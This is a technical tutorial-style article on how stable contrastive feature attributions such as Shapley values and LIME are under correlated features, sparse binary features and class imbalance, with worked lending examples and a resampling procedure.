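# Stability of Contrastive Feature Attributions under Correlated and Imbalanced Inputs

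## Feature attributions, contrasts and why a result may not repeat

A feature attribution gives each input of a model a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. These inputs, or features, can be columns in a table, words in a text or pixels in an image. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a statistical model, and an applicant asks why the model scored somebody else higher. The lender can answer with a feature attribution that shows how many points came from income and how many from the length of the credit record. That answer may change if the lender refits the model on another sample of loans, or on the same loans with a new random seed.

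*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, which suggests that the problem is common. As an illustration rather than a measured result, the paper describes a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to be strongly correlated in lending data. Across 20 fits that differ only in the random seed, income can come out as the main driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half.

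In the United States this has legal weight, because a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. It also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The order of the scores determines which reasons make such a short list, so the applicant receives different reasons if two features swap places across the cut-off.

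### From "why?" to "why this rather than that?"

For a case x with d features, a feature attribution is a list of d numbers. A positive number usually means that the feature raised the model's output, and a negative number usually means that it lowered it. In the many additive methods, the numbers add up to a fixed total, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) write as f(x) − f(r) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Here f is the model and r is the reference, the case or set of cases whose values replace those of features the method treats as absent. Common references are a row of zeros, the average case and a sample of the training data. So even the question "why did this applicant get this score?" involves a comparison with a reference, which the software often sets by default.

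A contrastive attribution divides the difference between an output and a stated alternative, called the foil, among the input features. The term "foil" comes from the philosophy of explanation, where "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", with P the fact and Q the foil. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation of why he drank water rather than nothing, but a bad explanation of why he drank water rather than tea, since tea would also have relieved his thirst. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, says that a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q.

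Foil and reference are easy to confuse because one case often serves as both. In a house-price example from *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), a comparable home is the foil and also supplies the reference values. The target home is 430 square feet smaller, and the attribution for floor area is a drop of about $27,000 in the predicted price. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) does the same for loans, picking a reference point among the accepted applicants and dividing the difference in predicted default risk among the predictors. When the foil is a class, it doesn't supply reference values. The question "Why 'decline' rather than 'send to a human reviewer'?" names a foil, but someone still has to choose the values that stand in for income when it is treated as absent.

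*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) includes a case study that shows how much the choice of comparison group can change feature attributions. A model that predicts default from five features gave one high-income borrower a risk of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. When the borrower was compared with all applications, whose average risk was 0.14, the attributions were 0.10 for the number of recently opened accounts and 0.00 each for credit score, income and debt ratio. When the same model was used to compare the same borrower with accepted applications only, whose average risk was 0.05, the attributions were 0.11 for recent accounts and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 for the other three features. The CFPB leaves the choice of comparison group to the lender, which may compare an applicant with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants.

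### The Shapley value, worked for two features

The most widely studied way of dividing the difference is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it shares out a group's winnings among the players. Applied to a model, the features are the players. Start from the reference, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how far the output moves at each switch. The movement can depend on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and average. In symbols,

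φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all d! orders, S is the set of features switched before feature i, and v(S) is the model's output with the features in S at the applicant's values and the rest at the reference values.

Sarpong and Commey use the product of two features, f = x₁ × x₂, which is about the smallest model in which the order matters. It works like a lending rule that gives one point to an applicant who has both a steady income (x₁) and a clean record (x₂), and nothing otherwise. The applicant has both and the reference has neither, so there is one point to divide between the two features.

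| Order of switching | Movement from income | Movement from record |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then record | 0 | 1 |
| Record, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We can also compare the same applicant with somebody who has a steady income but lacks the clean record. Switching income changes nothing in either order, because both people have the same value, and switching the record moves the score from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are therefore 0 for income and 1 for the record. They differ from the earlier values because the comparison is different, and each set is correct for its own comparison.

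The Shapley value is attractive because it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each game. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on this uniqueness result when it introduced SHAP, a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for model predictions.

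Uniqueness guarantees less than it seems to, though, because it holds only for a given v(S). Merrick and Taly compared several methods that all rest on the same theorem and got clearly different attributions for the same input, even with exact calculation. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) advise against these explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. A score difference between two named applicants is at least a definite quantity to divide, which is one reason to prefer a stated contrast.

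LIME and gradient methods are also common. LIME fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the original model's behaviour close to a single case. The coefficients of the linear model then serve as the attribution, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The best known, integrated gradients, adds up those slopes along a straight line from the reference to the case.

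### What can change between two runs

Some of the variation arises after the model is trained. LIME generates new nearby points at every call, and Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues note in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) that two calls on the same case can therefore give coefficients of different size or even opposite sign. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software therefore usually samples the orders in which features are added, unless the model is of a type that permits a shortcut, such as a decision tree. It often samples the reference cases too.

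Sampling the reference cases can by itself make an attribution unreliable. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a bicycle-rental model using 100 random reference cases, and the hour of the day received an attribution of −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. When they used the full test set as reference, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1, so the first attribution probably had the wrong sign. Using more reference cases is an easy way to fix this problem.

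More computing of that sort does not help when the model itself changes. Repeating the same training procedure with a new random seed can produce a different model that predicts about equally well, as in the lending illustration of Caraker and colleagues. New data can also change the model. Anyone claiming that a result is stable has to say which of these sources of variation the test covered.

Stability is how much an attribution stays the same when a specified part of the analysis is redrawn, while faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. If a model is refitted twenty times, each attribution can be perfectly faithful to its own refitted model, yet the attributions can still differ on which feature matters most.

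The literature has no settled terminology. Vascotto and colleagues use "robustness" for whether a fixed model gets similar explanations for similar inputs, and they measure that. An attribution can score well on their measure and still change completely when the lender refits the model.

### Three properties of data that are easy to run together

Correlated features are columns of the table that vary together, so they carry much of the same information. If applicants with high incomes nearly always have high savings, the data contain few people whose cases could show whether the outcome follows income or savings.

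A sparse binary feature is a yes-or-no column with very few "yes" values, such as a third-party guarantee that only a handful of borrowers have. Such a feature causes difficulty even when it isn't correlated with anything, because everything the model can learn about the guarantee comes from those few borrowers.

Class imbalance means that one outcome is much rarer than another, as when only 20 of 1,000 loans default. A table with balanced outcomes can still have a very rare feature, and a table with few defaults can have only common features. A remedy for one problem may therefore not fix the others. For example, rebalancing the classes does not remove the correlation between income and savings.

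The word "resampling" can also mislead, because in work on class imbalance it often means changing the mix of classes before training. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) uses it this way, testing SMOTE, a technique that adds synthetic cases of the rare class. On a credit dataset with 48 features, the SHAP importance rankings with and without SMOTE had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order. This result comes from one dataset and compares two ways of preparing the training data, so it does not show whether either ranking would hold for a new sample of borrowers.

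In stability analysis, resampling means repeating the analysis on redrawn data or with new seeds. According to *RoSHAP* (2026), researchers developing methods that choose features by their average absolute SHAP value have paid limited attention to instability under resampling, scores of exactly zero and strong correlation between predictors.

### The bootstrap

Ideally, the lender would collect more sets of 1,000 loans and refit the model on each. Because it has only one set, it can use the bootstrap, which treats that set as a stand-in for the population the loans came from.

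To bootstrap an attribution from a set of 1,000 loans, an analyst draws 1,000 times at random, returning each loan to the set before the next draw. Some loans appear two or three times, and about 37% are missing from a typical sample. The analyst fits the model to the drawn loans, computes the attribution for the same applicant against the same foil, and stores the result. After a few hundred rounds, the spread of the stored attributions estimates how much the result would have changed if the lender had happened to see other borrowers of the same kind.

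The bootstrap redraws only from the original 1,000 loans. If those loans all came from one city, every redrawn set does too, so the bootstrap cannot show how including borrowers from elsewhere would have changed the result.

### The running example

These effects can be calculated exactly in a small artificial example. A lender has 1,000 cases and fits a linear score by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the total squared error. The outcome is the sum of a constant, each feature times its true coefficient, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are four features. A and B might be income and savings, C the length of the credit record, and D a third-party guarantee. A, B and C are standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

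| Feature | Description | True coefficient | Variance | Variance the other features cannot predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correlated at 0.95 with B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0975 |
| B | correlated at 0.95 with A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0975 |
| C | independent of the rest | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| D | binary, "yes" in 3 cases, independent of the rest | 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The applicant is one standard deviation above the foil on A, B and C, and has the guarantee that the foil lacks, so every feature rises by one unit from the foil to the applicant. In a linear model, switching a feature changes the score by its coefficient times the change in the feature, regardless of which features were switched before it. Each feature's Shapley value in this contrast is therefore its coefficient. With the true coefficients, the attributions are 0.5 each for A, B and C, and 1 for the guarantee. The constant cancels in the difference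 between the two scores, so the applicant's score is 2.5 higher than the foil's.

The lender sees estimates instead of the true coefficients. Least squares has no random seed, so a second fit to the same data gives the same numbers, and any instability has to come from the data. All the numbers in the example are calculated from formulas, not simulated. The main formula gives the standard error of a coefficient, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

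standard error = σ / √(n × u),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of cases and u is the entry in the last column of the table. The formula keeps the features of the 1,000 cases fixed and redraws only the noise. A bootstrap redraws whole cases, so its results can differ, especially for D.

The standard error for C is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, so its attribution would fall between 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of repetitions. A and B each have less than a tenth of C's usable variance, because either one nearly determines the other. D has about 0.3% of C's usable variance, because its value is the same in 997 of the 1,000 cases.

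## Choosing the contrast and the way a feature is removed

The running example compared one applicant with one foil and took every missing value from that foil. Before any resampling starts, an analyst chooses what to compare the output with and which values replace a feature that the method treats as absent. Both choices change what the attribution measures. Two analysts who choose differently can therefore get different attributions from the same model even without sampling error, and more runs will not remove the difference.

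### Another case or a group of cases

Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, borrows three types of contrastive question from the philosophy of science: why an object has property P rather than Q, why it has P while another object has Q, and why it has P now but had Q at another time. A lender might have to explain why it declined an applicant rather than sending the application to a human reviewer, why that applicant scored lower than another, and why the applicant's score has dropped since last year. The last question, like the second, compares two cases, but both are the same person. In a language model, the foil (the alternative Q) is usually another token, which works like another class.

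If the analyst names no foil, Shapley values usually add up to the difference between f(x) and the model's average output. Kumar and colleagues point out that the values therefore explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average. There may be no case with that average output. For example, if a model gives half the applicants 0 and the other half 1, nobody scores 0.5. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging over every ordering of the features gives a good summary, because people explaining something pick out the few contrasts that matter to the listener.

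In a linear model the effect of the foil is easy to derive. Let f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Switching feature j from the foil's value r_j to the applicant's value x_j moves the output by w_j x_j − w_j r_j in every order, so the Shapley value is

φ_j = w_j(x_j − r_j).

For a reference group, r_j becomes the group's average value of the feature.

If the applicant and the foil have the same value for a feature, its attribution is therefore exactly zero in every refit. If they differ, the standard error of the attribution is the size of the gap times the standard error of the coefficient. In the running example, the attribution for C was 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03. With a foil two standard deviations below the applicant on C instead of one, both numbers double, to 1.0 and about 0.06, so the sign is no more certain than before. The ranking of features can still change, because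 the gap differs from feature to feature.

Sampling the members of a reference group adds error, as it did for the bicycle-rental model. The average of C over 100 sampled cases has a standard error of 0.1. Multiplying this by the coefficient of 0.5 gives an error of 0.05 in the attribution, more than the 0.03 from fitting the model. Using a fixed list of members removes the sampling error, whereas even a large sample may contain very few cases with a rare feature.

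Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that the comparison group should fit the question. One of his examples uses COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending. Watson trained a model to imitate COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. He compared the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk first with the whole dataset, then with 356 defendants who were at most 33 years old, had at least one prior offence and were in the lower half of predicted risk. The gap in the attribution for race between Black and white defendants was significantly larger with the narrower group (t = 3.87).

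Watson's procedure tries several candidate contrast groups and keeps the one whose attributions are most useful to the person asking. An analyst who does this has to repeat the selection in every resampling run, or fix the group before looking at any attributions. Otherwise, the spread across runs leaves out the variation that the selection causes.

A group can also serve as the foil when the model has no classes. Some networks output only a representation, a long list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) take an image's average similarity to one set of images, the corpus, subtract its average similarity to a foil set, and attribute the difference to the image's pixels. A user can then find the pixels that make an X-ray resemble abnormal X-rays rather than X-rays in general.

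The test of the method started from a blurred image, revealed its pixels in order of attribution, and tracked the probability that a classifier gave to the corpus class. A larger area under the probability curve means a better ordering. On X-rays of the same class as the corpus, one version of the method scored 0.840 with the foil and 0.701 without it, compared with 0.624 for a random order. These are averages over five runs, with 95% intervals of ±0.02 or less.

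Lin and colleagues used 1,500 foil images, a number they took from a bound on the sampling error of the similarity, and found that changing this number made no apparent difference to performance. But their intervals describe an average over 50 X-rays, and the attribution for a single X-ray could vary much more.

### Another class

A classifier with several classes usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z). If we divide the probability of class P by that of class Q, the sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives

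log(p_P / p_Q) = z_P − z_Q.

The difference between the logits of P and Q does not depend on any other class, so it is a natural quantity to divide among the input features when asking "why P rather than Q?"

We don't need a new method to divide it. Shapley values add up across games, so they also subtract:

φ_j(z_P − z_Q) = φ_j(z_P) − φ_j(z_Q).

For a linear model, the contrastive attribution of feature j for class P over class Q is (w_jP − w_jQ)(x_j − r_j). This identity requires the same reference and the same way of removing features for both classes.

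Rathi's software instead explains the two classes separately. For "why P?", it lists the features with positive Shapley values for P, and for "why not Q?", those with negative values for Q. For one iris flower, it listed petal width as the main reason for the predicted species and petal length as the main reason against the alternative. This can mislead when a feature supports both classes equally. If a short credit record adds 2 to the logit for "decline" and 2 to the logit for "send to a human reviewer", the software would list it as a reason for "decline". Subtracting one contribution from the other gives zero, which correctly shows that the record doesn't favour either outcome over the other.

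Subtracting also changes the noise. If a and b are the attributions of one feature for classes P and Q, then across repeated runs

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

When both have standard deviation s and their errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the contrast is s√(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the contrast |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 s |
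| 0.5 | 1.00 s |
| 0 | 1.41 s |
| −1 | 2.00 s |

Contrasting reduces the noise only if the correlation between the two classes' errors is above one half. Errors that push both classes the same way cancel. For example, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so two fits can predict identically and still give different attributions for a single logit. This shift does not change the difference between two logits. Errors that move the classes in opposite directions add up, which can happen when a few unusual training cases shift the model's preference from Q to P, raising P's logit and lowering Q's.

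If the lender in the running example fits two linear scores, one for each of two outcomes, to the same 1,000 cases, the errors in a feature's two coefficients have the same correlation as the noise in the two outcomes. The standard error for A is about 0.10 in each score. In the contrast, it is about 0.05 if the noise has a correlation of 0.9, and 0.14 if the noise is independent.

Subtracting one attribution from another removes signal as well as shared noise, so the difference can be less clear than either attribution alone. For example, attributions of 2.0 and 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, are both clearly positive, but their difference is only 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.13 and would have the wrong sign in about 7% of runs, compared with about 32% if the errors were independent. The analyst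 therefore has to compute both attributions in the same run and store their difference, because the noise they share within a run does not cancel when the results come from separate runs.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) reimplemented a class-contrast method published by Wang and Wang in 2022 and tested whether its results held. The method explains image classifiers by taking the attribution for one class and subtracting a weighted average of the attributions for all the others, with more weight on the likelier classes.

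Eriksson and colleagues trained a network on photographs of birds and selected images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the pixels with positive attributions for a class, then measured that class's probability relative to its closest competing class. For the second most likely class, this relative probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary attributions and to 0.759 with contrastive ones. For the most likely class, it rose from 0.712 to 0.747 with ordinary attributions and to 0.858 with contrastive ones. These results closely match those in the original paper.

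The contrast made almost no difference when one class dominated. On images where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive pixels left the leading class with a probability of 0.981 using ordinary attributions and 0.979 using contrastive ones. One explanation in the review is that the many unlikely classes cancel each other out in the weighted average, which isn't needed when the contrast is with a single named foil.

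The team could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, presumably because the original paper did not document how the heatmaps were drawn. The review also found an error in an equation and a misreported setting. The limit on pixel changes was given as 0.001, but Wang and Wang had used 0.003. The review adds that measuring results by probability favors a method that works from probabilities. The rebuild is good evidence that the numerical pattern does not depend on one team's code, but it did not measure how much a heatmap changes when the network is trained on new data.

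### Explanations that list changes

Some papers use "contrastive explanation" in another sense. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a contrastive reason as a set of features that can change the prediction when they take new values and all other features stay fixed. The result is a list of features without scores. Researchers usually want a list that is minimal in one of two senses. A list is subset-minimal if leaving out any feature means the rest can no longer change the prediction, and cardinally minimal if no shorter list can change it.

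Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 3 points and an applicant has 1. Higher income would add 2 points, higher savings 1 and a longer credit record 1. The applicant could reach 3 points through income alone or through savings and credit record together. Both lists of changes are subset-minimal, but only the income list is the shortest possible. A program that stops at the first subset-minimal list may return either one, depending on where it starts.

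Finding the shortest list can also take too long. Bassan and colleagues review earlier results showing that it can be done efficiently for decision trees but is NP-hard for neural networks, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

Shapley values don't provide such lists. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model that has a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the input gets an attribution of +2. This person's score is already at the maximum, so any change to x would lower it, even though the positive attribution could be read as a sign that a higher x would help.

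Since the results are sets, researchers measure their stability by overlap, usually with the Jaccard index. This is the number of features that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The two lists in the lending example have an overlap of 0 although both are correct, so a low overlap may mean that several good answers exist.

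The same measure works for attributions if we keep only the highest-scoring features. Nanavati and Prasad (2023) used it to test *CLIMAX*, a contrastive method related to LIME. CLIMAX replaces LIME's linear model of one class's probability with a small classifier, and balances the artificial points around the case so that every class is well represented.

The CLIMAX experiments generated 20 explanations in a row for each of 10 cases in four medical and radar datasets, using between 500 and 2,500 artificial points, and compared the top five features in every pair of runs. CLIMAX had a higher average overlap than LIME and its more stable variants, BayLIME and S-LIME, on all four datasets.

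That result is weaker evidence for using a contrast than the method's name suggests. All four datasets have only two classes, so an argument for one class is also an argument against the other, and the contrast doesn't change the question. The gain may well come from the balanced sampling. The test may also have held S-LIME back, because S-LIME decides how many points it needs and the test capped that at 1.5 times the starting number. The random forest being explained stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measured only the noise from the artificial points, not how credit can move between correlated features after a refit.

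Overlap scores also depend on the number of features. Two random choices of five features have an expected overlap of 0.47 in one dataset, which has 8 features, and 0.09 in another, which has 34. A score of 0.5 would therefore be close to chance in the first dataset and far above it in the second.

### Filling in an absent feature

With a single foil, absent features take the foil's values. With a reference group or a whole dataset, there are two common options. Marginal removal keeps the features in S at the applicant's values, takes the rest from a randomly chosen reference case, and averages the model's output over many such draws. It ignores any relation between the features it keeps and those it replaces. Conditional removal averages only over values that go with the features in S. If the applicant has a high income, it fills in savings typical of people with high incomes. In symbols,

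marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two can disagree even about a trivial model. Suppose we want to explain the output of f = x₁, which does not use x₂, at the point (1, 1). Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If we know only that x₂ is 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.9.

| Features at the applicant's values | Marginal v | Conditional v |
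|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, x₁ moves the output by 1 in both orders and x₂ never moves it, so the attributions are (1, 0). Under conditional removal, x₁ moves the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.55. x₂ moves it by 0.9 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.45. Both pairs of attributions add up to 1, and neither has any sampling error.

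Published descriptions do not always match the software. Kumar and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper defines v(S) conditionally, while its general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, uses marginal draws. Some authors also call marginal removal "interventional", whereas Watson reserves that word for a third option that uses a causal model of how the features affect each other. The term "SHAP values" alone therefore does not identify which quantity was computed.

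### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the application. Marginal attributions are true to the model because they describe what the function does with each input, whereas conditional attributions are true to the data because they describe what each feature reveals about the output, including through other features. In their two examples, marginal removal worked better for credit risk and conditional removal for biological discovery. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends marginal removal for explaining a model and conditional removal for exploring relationships in data.

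The main objection to conditional removal is that it gives credit to features the model never uses, as it did to x₂ above. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows this in a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to data on 442 patients. The model gave 7 of its 10 features a coefficient of zero, but conditional removal still assigned them non-zero attributions. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

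Others regard the same property as an advantage. If a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, marginal removal gives race an attribution of zero, while conditional removal can reveal the connection. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) reports that researchers once treated marginal removal as an easy approximation to conditional removal, and that some later came to prefer it because it always gives unused features zero. The paper mainly uses conditional removal.

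Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues derive this for a dataset with a redundant copy of one feature, and their formulas apply to the example above. Adding an exact copy of x₂ to the table lowers the attribution of x₁ from 0.55 to 0.40 and gives x₂ and its copy 0.30 each. The model still uses only x₁, but the two columns it ignores receive 0.60 in total, more than x₁ does.

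Conditional removal is also hard to estimate because it requires knowing how every subset of features relates to the rest, which data rarely show directly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider averaging over the training cases that match the applicant. When every value is unique, as is often true of continuous features, the first feature switched singles out the applicant and receives the entire difference. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to produce this result.

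Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on the cut-off for a near match. Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Marginal values are much simpler to estimate, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* explains. They can also show which of two correlated features, such as weight and body mass index, a model relies on.

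Critics of marginal removal object that it evaluates the model on cases that do not occur. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, x₂ is below −1 in about 16% of the reference cases. Combining such a value with x₁ = 1 puts x₂ more than four standard deviations below its mean among cases with x₁ = 1. The model had no data there from which to learn a sensible output. Using a single foil doesn't avoid this problem, since combining one person's income with another's savings may be just as unrealistic.

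This weakness can be exploited. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so the resulting explanations looked fair. Watson replies that an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned may not mind impossible cases such as teenage grandmothers, and may even want to see how the model handles them.

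When a lender has to give an applicant reasons, the CFPB's requirement points towards marginal removal, because conditional removal could attribute the decision to a factor the model never scored. Checking for hidden proxies calls for conditional removal, or for a causal model if someone can defend one.

### Repeatable answers from impossible cases

An attribution can be stable even if computing it involves querying the model on impossible cases. Suppose half of a lender's customers have a mortgage and make mortgage payments, and the other half have no mortgage and make no payments. Nobody has one without the other. Two models both give 1 point to the first group and 0 to the second. Both would also give 0 to someone who makes payments without a mortgage. They differ only for someone who has a mortgage but makes no payments: the plain model gives 1 point and the odd model gives 5.

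We can explain the score of a mortgage holder against all customers, whose average score is 0.5.

| Model and removal | Attribution for mortgage | Attribution for payments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Odd model, marginal | 1.5 | −1 |
| Either model, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Judging by the odd model's marginal attributions, the customer loses a point for making payments, but no real customer has ever lost a point this way. The attributions are exact, so repeating the calculation will not change them. A bootstrap may not help either, because the resampled data still contain no customer with only one of the two features. If the training procedure always extrapolates to such customers in the same way, every refit gives the same ranking, and the flip rate (the share of runs that rank two features in the opposite order to the majority) is zero.

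Resampling can reveal the problem only if the refitted models happen to disagree about the impossible cases. It is more reliable to save the mixed cases that the software creates, count how many break a known rule or lie far from any real case, and measure how much the attributions change without them. Conditional removal avoids the impossible cases here, but it produces the same attributions for both models, so it cannot show that one of them is odd.

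### Sampling that respects correlation

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to build correlation into the explanation itself. In *Corr-SHAP*, El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) fit a multivariate normal distribution to the features and replace each absent feature with the value the distribution predicts from the features that are present. They also sample fewer subsets of highly correlated features, then reweight the results to correct for this. Filling in a single predicted value is an approximation, because a nonlinear model's output at the average input differs from its average output.

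They trained one boosted decision tree model per dataset and compared the attributions with those of two existing methods, Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP. The median ratio to Kernel SHAP was 1.00 on every dataset, but the ratio to Leverage SHAP varied.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Correlation | Median ratio to Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | moderate | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | mostly weak | 0.89 |
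| Synthetic, four linked features | 1,000 | 10 | about 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Synthetic, five linked features | 2,000 | 15 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.72 |

The results don't establish El Hamdi and colleagues' conclusion that their method gives more stable rankings across runs. The ratios compare the typical size of attributions from different methods, and the plots show how attributions spread over cases and features within one trained model. Supporting the conclusion would require repeating the runs and reporting the variation between them.

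The synthetic data with four linked features also show how much the evaluation of a method depends on how features are removed. The outcome in these data depends only on the sign of x₁. Corr-SHAP divided the credit evenly among all four linked features, while Leverage SHAP gave nearly all of it to x₁. El Hamdi and colleagues count Corr-SHAP's result as a success and Leverage SHAP's as a failure, but for someone who wants to know what produced the outcome, Leverage SHAP's result is more accurate.

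Smith and Zaiane (2026), in *Enhancing Stability in Rule-Based Post-Hoc Explanations*, test stability against a wider source of variation than CLIMAX did. Most such studies redraw only the artificial points around a case, but Smith and Zaiane also vary the data from which the explainer generates those points. Their explainer, BARBE, uses rules to describe a model's behaviour near a case. They changed it to draw correlated points from a multivariate normal distribution and to balance the classes.

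Across seven datasets and two types of model, the changes sharply increased BARBE's stability, and the version with both changes did better than S-LIME and LORE, another rule-based explainer. That version uses both correlated points and balanced classes, so its lead over the other methods cannot be attributed to correlation alone.

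## Designing the resampling and measuring agreement

The CLIMAX experiments redrew only the artificial points around a case. An analyst can redraw five parts of an analysis, each to answer a different question.

| What the analyst redraws | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The explainer's random samples | Would the same software give the same result for this model, case and foil? |
| The reference set | Would another sample of comparison cases give the same result? |
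| The cases explained (for a language model, the prompts) | Would an average over cases hold for other cases scored by this model? |
| The training data | Would a model fitted to other borrowers of the same kind give the same result? |
| The training seed | Would retraining on the same data give the same result? |

Redrawing the cases matters for global importance scores, which average the absolute attributions of many cases. If the model stays fixed, this resampling doesn't measure how refitting would change the scores, though it is easy to mistake for a full bootstrap because both resample data.

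In the running example, A and B have the same true coefficient, but the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.2, so a fit that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 is ordinary. Suppose the analyst keeps that model and resamples the 1,000 cases. If A and B are normally distributed, their average absolute attributions are about 0.48 and 0.32, and the gap is more than ten times its standard error, so A comes first in practically every resample. If the lender collected new loans and refitted the model, B would come first about half the time.

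### The procedure

1. Write down the case, the foil, the output, the reference and the way of removing features. Keep them the same in every run, except for any part under test.
2. Let the claim decide what to redraw. "This model relied more on income than on savings" needs new explainer samples. "Income predicts default better than savings among borrowers like these" needs new training data as well.
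3. Choose the measure of agreement, and the value that would count as unstable, before looking at any results.
4. In each run, redraw the chosen parts and refit the model if the training data or seed changed. Compute both sides of the contrast in the same run, and store every feature's attribution with its sign.
5. Run the explainer several more times with nothing changed except its seed. The variation between these runs is the noise floor.
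6. Report what varied, what stayed fixed, how many runs there were and how far the results spread.

Any earlier choice that used the data, such as screening features, tuning the model or selecting a comparison group, belongs inside step 4. The algorithm in *RoSHAP* puts preprocessing and optional feature screening before the bootstrap loop. Screening there leaves one source of variation out of the spread, because screening another sample might have kept different features.

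### Splitting the variance with a nested design

Redrawing everything at once gives the total variation but doesn't show where it comes from. A nested design does. The lender fits several models on redrawn data and runs the explainer several times on each. For an attribution φ and a fitted model m,

Var(φ) = Var(E[φ | m]) + E(Var[φ | m]).

The first term is the variance between models, after averaging out the explainer's noise. The second is the average variance between explainer runs on the same model.

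Suppose there are 20 models with five explainer runs each. Across runs on the same model, the attribution for income has a variance of 0.0009, and the 20 five-run averages have a variance of 0.0100. Each average includes a fifth of the explainer's variance, so the models contribute 0.0100 − 0.0009/5, or about 0.0098. Adding the explainer's 0.0009 gives a total variance of 0.0107 for a single run, of which 92% comes from the models. Removing all of the explainer's variance would lower the standard deviation only from 0.104 to 0.099, so the lender should use its computing time for more refits.

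To separate the effect of the training data from that of the training seed, the lender trains several models with different seeds on each redrawn dataset. Ten datasets with four seeds and five explainer runs require 40 fits and 200 explanations. The same subtraction then works at the dataset level for variances, but not for flip rates or rank correlations, which aren't additive. For those, the analyst can compare disagreement within models with disagreement across models.

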